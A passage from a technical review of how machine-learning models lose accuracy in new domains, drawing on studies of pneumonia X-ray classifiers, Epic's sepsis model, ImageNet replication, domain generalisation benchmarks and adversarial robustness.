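The rise in the third column is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a clue. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval there is 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced group and 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest-scoring group, so the two overlap.

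Performance did not always drop at a new hospital. The networks trained on a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital they were trained on, within the margin of error. The network trained on both had the highest Indiana score in the first table, so pooling the data may have helped. But 0.931 would have been a badly misleading forecast of performance at a third hospital.

Testing in a new hospital does not expose every shortcut. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and which are often visible in X-rays labelled as showing one. A network that had learned to detect the tube could score well in every hospital that treats the condition but miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated.

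### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data. Which of these models it produces is more or less arbitrary, and they may behave differently on other data. This problem differs from that of training data that favour a shortcut, which one would expect every model trained on them to learn.

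One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, in which each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for *D* days. Cases initially grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, and the early case numbers determine only that rate. It is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.4 and *D* = 5. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 15% in the second.

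Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers, so many different settings can fit the same training data yet perform differently on new data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the original photographs did little to predict its rank on the pixelated ones.

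They found a similar pattern in ten networks that detect eye disease in diabetic patients from photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new one. The new camera type supplied only 287 images, but the extra variation was larger than chance would easily explain.

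A hospital that has tested one version of a classifier on its own images can't assume that a retrained version will do equally well on those images, even if the developer used the same data and reports the same score.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ideally, a developer could calculate how bad the error might become before moving to a new hospital. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind. For a classifier *h* from a family *H*, such as all networks of one design, the error in the target domain *T* is at most

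$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

The first term is the error in the source domain *S*, where the training data came from. An ordinary test measures it.

The middle term measures the difference between the two domains that this family of classifiers can detect. Two classifiers in the family may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and the term is the largest such difference in disagreement rates for any pair. Estimating it requires images from both hospitals but no diagnoses.

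The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single member of the family could achieve, adding its errors in the two domains. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well in both places, and training on the source domain alone offers little hope for the target. (The full theorem has a further term for estimating the divergence from a limited number of images.)

The proof compares *h* with the classifier that achieves λ. In the target domain, *h* can be wrong only where that classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement in the target domain exceeds that in the source domain by at most the middle term. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

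If the source error were 8%, the middle term 10% and λ 5%, the error in the new hospital could not exceed 23%. Real values are seldom this low. Given the recognition rates that Zech and colleagues reported, a network that answers "yes" to NIH images and one that always answers "no" would disagree on 99.95% of NIH images and at most 0.02% of Mount Sinai images. The middle term is then at least 99.9%, so the bound on the error rate is about 100% or more, which is uninformative. Yet the AUC of the network trained at NIH fell only from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai.

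The middle term counts every difference that the family could detect, including those that don't affect the diagnosis. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give the example of cat and dog photographs in which the top-left pixel is always red during training and yellow afterwards. This pixel alone can push the divergence to its maximum, although nobody would expect it to make a practical system fail. They write that the condition for a useful bound "seems virtually never to be satisfied" in the cases people care about.

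λ presents a different difficulty, since estimating it requires diagnoses from the new hospital. With enough of those, the developer could simply measure the classifier's error there. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) proposes a bound that its authors say developers can estimate from samples, but measuring a change in the relation between images and diagnoses still requires diagnoses from both places.

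Breitholtz and Johansson examined 25 published bounds on error and calculated four, two from the literature and two they adapted, on images of digits and on chest X-rays. They had arranged the data to satisfy the usual assumptions, but all four bounds still exceeded 100%. Using part of the training data to choose a better starting point for the calculation lowered some to informative values. But these guarantees applied to the average of many randomly varied networks, whereas a hospital would use a single network.

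The theorem is more useful for explaining why performance changes than for calculating by how much. It separates failures caused by unfamiliar inputs, which better data might fix, from failures that occur because the same input has different correct answers in the two domains.

### Does very broad training data remove the problem?

Many current models learn from very large collections of text or images before a developer adapts them to a particular task. If the collection already includes images from hundreds of hospitals, images from another hospital may not differ in any way that affects the model's performance.

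Aaronson and colleagues' theorem gives this argument some support. It shows that a classifier that depends on only a few features of the input will do well in a new domain if those features, and the features that determine the right answer, follow the same distribution as in training. All other features can change arbitrarily, and the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Broad training data help to satisfy the condition on distributions. If the top-left pixel is red in some training photographs and yellow in others, a classifier that swaps cats and dogs whenever the pixel is yellow will make mistakes in training, and the training procedure can reject it. In practice, it is difficult to know which features a large network uses.

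D'Amour and colleagues' tests of image classifiers give an early indication of how much broader training data helps. A larger network first trained on about 300 million images averaged 55.5% accuracy on pixelated photographs, compared with 19.7% for a smaller network trained only on ImageNet. However, versions of the larger network that differed only in the final stage of training still varied much more in accuracy on some kinds of distorted photograph than on ordinary ones.

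Broader training data also doesn't resolve disagreement over the right answer. Zech and colleagues counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as pneumonia if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the one behind the NIH labels. Two identical images could therefore have different correct labels, and a network given only the image can't get both right, however much data it is trained on. Training data also can't establish the prevalence of disease in a clinic it doesn't cover. Each added source has its own disease rate and its own marks on the images, and this combination produced the shortcut in the pneumonia study.

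*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies Ben-David and colleagues' bound by analogy to broadly trained models for robots. It argues that further training can change the data a model learns from, but not the distance between two domains, which is a property of the domains themselves. Training on data from the new setting reduces the weight of that distance in the bound. For a broadly trained model, the question is then whether its data include anything close to the setting where it will work.

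Very broad training data also make that question harder to answer, because test items, or close copies of them, end up in the training data. This is called *leakage*, and it means a model can answer from memory. Suppose 30% of a test has leaked, and a model gets all of those items right and 60% of the rest. Its score is 72%, 12 points higher than it would be on new items.

Leakage can occur in small collections too. The NIH set has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, so splitting the images at random would put X-rays from many patients in both the training and test data. Zech and colleagues prevented this by splitting the data by patient. A developer who trains on much of the public internet has no such simple fix, because a published test may have been copied, translated or discussed on pages that nobody can fully trace. A high score on a public test from another hospital could then mean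 that the model works well at new hospitals, or that its training data included the test. Testing the model on X-rays that the hospital has never published would help to distinguish these explanations.

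## How much do systems lose in new domains, and what reduces the loss?

Some models perform as well in a new domain as in their original one, while others do no better than guessing, so developers cannot assume a standard loss. The most informative studies test the same model in both domains.

### ImageNet, built a second time

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to the originals and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they drew photographs from the same larger collection as the originals, and two graduate students labelled them. The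 new ImageNet set contained 10,000 photographs and the new CIFAR-10 set contained 2,000.

All the classifiers they tested did worse on the new photographs.

| Classifier | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: highest original score | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG, an older network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| ImageNet: highest original score | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
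| ImageNet: AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since the margin of error for 10,000 photographs is at most one percentage point. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had spent years choosing designs and settings that happened to suit the old test photographs. In that case, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because their developers had the most opportunity to tune them in this way. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and on ImageNet a simple formula predicted the new accuracy from the old one, both in percent:

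$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original ImageNet photographs corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was 1.69 points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest photographs from their pool of candidates, the classifiers recovered their original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

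Old test scores therefore ranked the classifiers well but predicted their accuracy on the new photographs poorly. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) later noted in *Accuracy on the Line* that people do about equally well on the old and new CIFAR-10 photographs, so the added difficulty affects machines more than people. They also tested classifiers trained on ImageNet and never on CIFAR-10. These lost less accuracy than classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 but still lost some, so training on the original collection accounts for only part of the drop.

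The rebuilt ImageNet set is now a standard test. The OECD's catalogue of tools lists Robustness Metrics, a software library that includes it. A company could run the test in an afternoon, but a test on photographs of everyday objects won't show how well an X-ray classifier will perform in another hospital.

The same reasoning applies to language models, whose training data may include a published test. A tester can reword the questions, translate them or replace them with tasks from real professional work, then give a model both versions. If it scores 80% on the original questions and 65% on the reworded ones, it may have memorised the originals, or the rewording may have made them harder. Testing several models helps to separate these explanations, especially if some finished training before the questions were published. A drop caused by memorisation should appear only in the later models,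 while harder questions should lower every model's score. When a tester moves an agent to unfamiliar software, its score may also fall because a task takes more steps in the new program. Having people do the same tasks in both programs would show how much of the loss comes from the extra steps.

### WILDS and the choice of hard cases

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. One tests models on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras that supplied no training data. In another, models are trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and scored on the region where they do worst. A third tests models on tissue samples from breast cancer patients at a hospital that supplied no training data.

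For each dataset, *WILDS* compares how well standard models perform inside and outside the domain they were trained on. A fair comparison is difficult because a model that does badly on photographs from a new camera may be unfamiliar with the camera's position, or the animals there may be hard for any model to identify. To separate these causes, a tester needs to measure how well a model does on those photographs after training on similar ones from the same camera, which may not have taken enough. *WILDS* therefore chooses the baseline case by case.

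WILDS includes only datasets that showed large drops in performance, and leaves out others in which the data changed but performance did not fall much. This makes sense for a collection meant to help people develop remedies, but an average over WILDS would overstate the loss that a developer should expect from a typical move to a new domain.

### A sepsis model in hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63.

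Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, at the alert threshold studied. It still raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures partly reflects a difference in what the two sides measured, so not all of it is a loss from moving to a new hospital. In the University of Michigan IHPI news release *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that measure by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one in official surveillance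 and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but he did not consider its definition clinically meaningful. A hospital that relied on Epic's figure would have been misled whether the gap came from the new setting or the different definition.

Other hospitals obtained very different results with the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs in external tests from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic had claimed.

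Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems after the new version went into use. The table also includes a type of case that the model does not score, which affects its overall performance.

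| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of scored cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left without a usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, so its average score across the hospitals in the study was no worse than the developer had predicted. The old version ran in the background on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84. This comparison is much fairer than comparing results from the 2021 and 2026 studies, which used different definitions of sepsis.

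Performance still varies widely between hospitals. The model did worst in the two large academic centres, where patients are sicker and more of them develop sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict. The figures also depend on what counts as one prediction. The AUCs in the table are for whole hospital visits. When the researchers tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.86, and staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case.

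By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic. More than a hundred organisations were still using version 1.

### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues' formula was an early example of a pattern that Miller and colleagues found across many kinds of data. Miller's team trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and much simpler methods, and tested each on data from its original domain and from a new one. When they plotted each model's accuracy in the new domain against its accuracy in the original one, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line for many pairs of domains.

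Plain percentages don't work well for this graph, because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100% and a straight line can. The CIFAR-10 formula with slope 1.69 would give a model with 43% accuracy a new score of zero, although guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Miller and colleagues therefore transformed both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near its two ends. The line is then

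$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}) + b$$

where *a* is the slope and *b* the intercept. The fit is measured by R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Original data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
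| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model of why such lines appear. Imagine two classes as round clouds of points in a space with *d* dimensions, centred on μ and −μ and each with spread σ. A linear classifier θ separates them with a flat boundary. Its accuracy depends on how far the centres lie from the boundary, relative to the spread:

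$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

In the new domain, let the centres move closer together by a factor α and the spread grow by a factor γ. Let the centres also shift by an amount β in a random direction Δ. Substituting these changes gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

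The last term differs between classifiers, but a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given θ, so the term is close to zero. That leaves a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5%, and one with 99% falls to about 94.8%.

Tuning a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data from the original domain moved it along the line but not above it. These changes improve performance in the new domain by a predictable amount but do not remove the gap.

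Fitting the line requires correct labels from the new domain, which a developer may not have. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead measures how often two models give the same answer, which needs no labels, and finds that agreement in the two domains also falls on a line. Developers can use that line to predict accuracy in the new domain. However, the pattern holds for only some changes of domain, and without labels developers can't be sure whether theirs is one of them.

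### When the line breaks

The pattern did not hold for the breast tissue images. Among models that were 95% accurate on tissue from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 95% down to about 50%, no better than chance. The hospitals stain and scan their samples differently. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation. Training on altered versions of the images reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it.

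This exception matters more for medicine than the consistent results on photographs. If two tissue classifiers scored equally at the hospitals where they were developed, another hospital would learn almost nothing from those scores about which one to buy.

Random noise is another exception. R² was only 0.44 when Miller and colleagues added the same amount of independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 photographs, but it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of correlations as the photographs. The simplified model predicts this because its line depends on the spread keeping the same shape. The line also disappears if someone chooses the shift Δ with knowledge of the classifiers, as an attacker does, because Δ is then no longer a random direction.

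Models with higher accuracy in the original domain can even do worse in the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that this can happen when training data combines wrong labels with many irrelevant features. A network can fit a wrong label only by using some irrelevant detail of the image, and relying on such details may do little harm until they change. Labels taken from radiologists' reports, as in the pneumonia study, are likely to contain errors, so medical developers have some reason to worry about this effect.

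### Training for stability across domains

If more of the same data only moves a model along the line, one alternative is to train on several domains and make the model rely on what they have in common. Researchers have developed dozens of methods for this, known as *domain generalisation*. CORAL, for example, adjusts a network so that its internal features have the same averages and correlations in every training domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a network to produce features for which the same final classifier is the best one in every training domain.

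Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested whether these methods work better than ordinary training, which pools the data and minimises the average error. Earlier results were hard to compare because each paper used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, with nine training methods and seven image collections, one of which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held back one domain at a time for testing, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method, and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

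Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in the unseen domains, compared with 67.2% for CORAL, the best of the specialised methods, and 66.0% for IRM. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point under any of the three procedures for choosing settings. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published averages on four collections, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed to a larger network, more data, careful tuning and training on altered versions of the images.

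The advantage of invariant risk minimization (IRM) over ordinary training can depend on how the settings are chosen. On an artificial image dataset in which the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when researchers chose the settings using labelled data from the test domain. When they used only data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. IRM may therefore be able to find stable features, but a developer with no data from the new domain could not have told which settings would find them. A developer with labelled data from that domain could train on it directly.

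### Does the DomainBed result still hold?

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares specialised training methods with ordinary training for models that use a phone's motion sensors to infer what its owner is doing. The models had no pretraining. None of the specialised methods was significantly better than ordinary training overall, and several were significantly worse in one of the two test settings. The best specialised method gained 0.8 points over ordinary training on average, which could be due to chance, although it gained about two points on two network designs.

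The result needs qualifying for models that begin with large-scale pretraining. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with a version of CLIP, a model that learns from hundreds of millions of images and their captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training by choosing the label whose text fits it best. They used five of the DomainBed collections and grouped the test images by how well the pretrained model had matched each one with its correct label before any further training.

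| Training after pretraining | All images | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Ordinary, including data from the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CORAL was again no better than ordinary training. Ordinary training made the model six points worse than it was without further training, apparently because the model lost some of what it had learned from the captions. CLIPood, which keeps the model close to its pretrained state during training, was 12.6 points better than ordinary training. Specialised methods can therefore now help, but the successful ones mainly preserve what the model learned in pretraining, whereas the older ones were designed to find features common to the training domains.

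The size of that advantage is uncertain because more careful tuning might remove part of it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz searched for good settings for ordinary training, whereas Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tests another approach, giving the model a short description of each image's domain, such as "a pencil sketch". This improved on ordinary pooled training for most of the pretrained models tested, but the gain was marginal for the largest ones. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still cites the DomainBed result as the reason for a new comparison, this time of models that combine several types of data.

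### What broad pretraining can and cannot replace

Broad pretraining sometimes lifts a model above the line that relates accuracy in the original domain to accuracy in the new one. In Miller and colleagues' wildlife camera tests, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. In their satellite image tests, pretraining raised accuracy in both domains, but the models stayed on the same line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet photographs show objects from many angles, which helps with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead. If they are right, varied pretraining data helps only when it covers the kind of change the model will face.

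Teterwak and colleagues also found that CLIPood's accuracy fell by 27.6 points between well-matched and poorly matched images. The model that had also trained on the test domain fell by 15.2 points, so some of those images are harder, but that still leaves a considerable gap of 12.4 points. The worst results came from wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras, where CLIPood scored 58.5% and the model that had trained on data from the test cameras scored 92.4%. A few thousand labelled images from the new place may help a developer more than a better training method.

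Developers without such images can imitate some of the variety by altering the images they have. DomainBed's standard recipe crops, flips and recolours photographs at random and turns some grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this as removing features. If colour varies at random during training, the network can't rely on it. The method works when the developer guesses correctly which features will change, but it can do harm when the task depends on one of the altered features, as classifying skin disease probably depends on colour.

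### Adjusting the model locally

A hospital with some data of its own can adjust the model after it arrives. The smallest adjustment is *recalibration*, which corrects the model's probabilities without changing how it ranks patients. If only the prevalence of the disease has changed, from π to π′, the corrected probability *p*′ follows from the original *p*:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

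For the two clinics described earlier, where 10% and 1% of patients were ill, the formula adjusts a 50% chance of illness at the first clinic to 8.3% at the second.

Recalibration doesn't change the order in which a model ranks patients, so it leaves the AUC unchanged. The first Epic model had an AUC of 0.63 in Michigan and would have remained poor at telling patients apart, whatever threshold or correction the hospital applied.

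Fine-tuning goes further by continuing to train the model on local data, and it can change the ranking. All four health systems in the 2026 study fine-tuned the second version of Epic's model on their own past patients before using it. The results are encouraging, but Wong and colleagues could not say how the model would have performed without fine-tuning. The new version also used a different type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its design, so the study does not show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning.

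Even after fine-tuning, the threshold that caught 60% of scored cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. Each hospital therefore has to set its own threshold, and a small hospital may see too few sepsis patients in a year to set one precisely.

### Declining to answer

A system can also refer unfamiliar cases to a person, usually whenever its confidence falls below a set minimum. This works less well in a new domain than in the original one because the confidence scores may also become unreliable, as they did when D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease networks received images from a new type of camera. Teterwak and colleagues' measure of how well an image matches its label would not help either, because calculating it requires the correct label.

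A simple rule based on missing information is more dependable. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its second model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because its own tests found that these scores vary too much. The 2026 study followed this advice by leaving out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% in Michigan, because hospitals differ in how quickly they can take and process blood.

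The AUCs therefore cover only the patients for whom the model gave a usable score. A threshold that catches 60% of the sepsis cases among them catches about 54% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 42% in Michigan. Abstaining may still be right, since an unreliable score could send staff to the wrong patient. But the hospital then needs another way to find the sepsis patients without a usable score, who were nearly a third of all sepsis patients in Michigan.

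## Does protection against attack also help in new domains?

A hospital choosing between two X-ray classifiers might pick the one that better withstands tampering, expecting it to also work better with unfamiliar machines and patients. That would make sense if robustness were a single property that systems have to different degrees. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

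In the synthetic conditions, the testers altered existing photographs by adding noise, blur or simulated weather, or attacked them with projected gradient descent. The natural conditions used unaltered photographs from a new source, such as the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Developers had tried to make 86 of the models robust, for example through adversarial training, and had trained another 30 on far more data than usual.

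### Separating robustness from accuracy

Because more accurate models also tend to do better on new photographs, Taori and colleagues measured how far each model was above the line that relates the two accuracies. They called this distance *effective robustness*:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is the accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with the same original score. A defence that reduces accuracy everywhere can move a model above the line and still leave it less accurate on the new photographs than before. They therefore also measured *relative robustness*, the change the defence makes to accuracy on the new photographs. A useful defence has to improve both measures.

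Among the models with a defence or extra data, effective robustness to attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet set. For noise, blur and other corruptions, the correlation was 0.24. Resistance to attack therefore did not help predict how these models would handle new photographs. The correlations may be low partly because there was little effective robustness to predict. Even the standouts among the more accurate models were only one or two points above the line, and they owed that to extra training data.

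Adversarial training helped with some natural changes. In one test, a model classified a series of nearly identical video frames, and only its worst answer counted. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the line on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But for one common network design, relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the ordinary versions got more of the videos right. The results were better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart.

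### Fine detail and broad shading

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for these mixed results. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Patterns with a high spatial frequency change from one pixel to the next, like the grain in a noisy X-ray, while those with a low spatial frequency change gradually, like a haze over half a lung. Noise and blurring mainly affect the high-frequency patterns, and fog and reduced contrast mainly affect the low-frequency ones.

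The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Change to the photographs | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% |

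Yin and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad shading, which would make it more accurate when the detail is corrupted and less accurate when the shading is. To test this, they trained a network without adversarial examples, behind a filter that removed fine detail from every image. Its accuracy rose to 87.7% under glass blur but fell to 81.9% in fog and 69.2% under reduced contrast, so removing fine detail is enough to produce the pattern.

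The explanation works less well in the other direction. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog. If matching the frequencies were enough, this should have helped with fog, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network cannot easily learn to ignore broad shading, because it carries most of the information in photographs.

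Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how the results are averaged. Average accuracy under corruption rose by almost four points. But if one divides the error rate for each corruption by that of the ordinary network and averages the ratios, adversarial training increased errors by 8%, largely because errors in fog nearly tripled. A developer selling a camera for foggy roads could therefore truthfully advertise the gain in average accuracy, even though the training made the network much worse in fog.

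The best method in the comparison was AutoAugment, which trains a network on a varied mix of altered images. It averaged 86% accuracy on corrupted images and beat the ordinary network on 14 of the 15 types of corruption. Its designers had tuned it for accuracy on unaltered photographs, not for resistance to attack.

### Why robust models can still be better starting points

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, seem at first to contradict all this. They retrained ImageNet models for 12 other image-classification tasks and found that adversarially trained models did as well as ordinary ones or better. When they retrained only the final layer, the adversarially trained models reached 81.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the ordinary ones 60.1%. When they retrained the whole network, the gap narrowed, with accuracies of 89.2% and 86.2%,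 and on several other tasks it disappeared.

The robust models did better on the new tasks, although they were worse at the old one. Strong adversarial training lowered one network design's accuracy on ImageNet from 73.7% to 56.8%, but after retraining, the robust version scored 97.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.1% for the ordinary version. Salman and colleagues suggest that adversarial training produces features closer to those people use, which would be consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features.

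Taori and colleagues tested finished classifiers on photographs from a new source, without any retraining. Salman and colleagues trained each model on labelled images from the new task and then tested it on more images of the same kind, so the final test involved no change of domain. Their result shows that robust models can be good starting points for retraining. A hospital with thousands of labelled X-rays might benefit from retraining a robust model, but a hospital that installs a finished classifier without retraining it can't expect the same benefit. Salman and colleagues also did not measure whether the retrained models still resisted attack.

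### What larger models have changed

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report that larger models tend to be more robust to altered images. They tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly. On average, this rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for a model ten times as large and 3.2 points lower for one with ten times as much training data. Data quality also mattered. The best model, from the DINOv2 family, which is trained on carefully selected images, had a rate of 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as much data came close to that rate but did not match it.

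Zimmerli and colleagues call all their alterations attacks, but these included random noise, blur and changes of artistic style, and none used the models' gradients. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform against an attacker with full knowledge of them. In a smaller experiment that is more relevant to protection, networks trained on photographs overlaid with geometric patterns could handle patterns with new shapes but not new colours.

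*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports 7,200 measurements on 40 pretrained models after adversarial fine-tuning. Models with adversarial pretraining were the best starting point when little computing power was available for fine-tuning. When more was available, ordinary pretraining on large labelled datasets often gave better protection against unfamiliar attacks and corruptions. All the attacks and corruptions tested were synthetic. The study cites Laugros and colleagues (2021) to justify this, who found that robustness to a broad range of synthetic changes predicts robustness to natural ones better than Taori and colleagues' results suggest. If so, testing a model on a varied set of corruptions could give a developer some early warning of problems in a new domain, but testing it against one type of attack would not.

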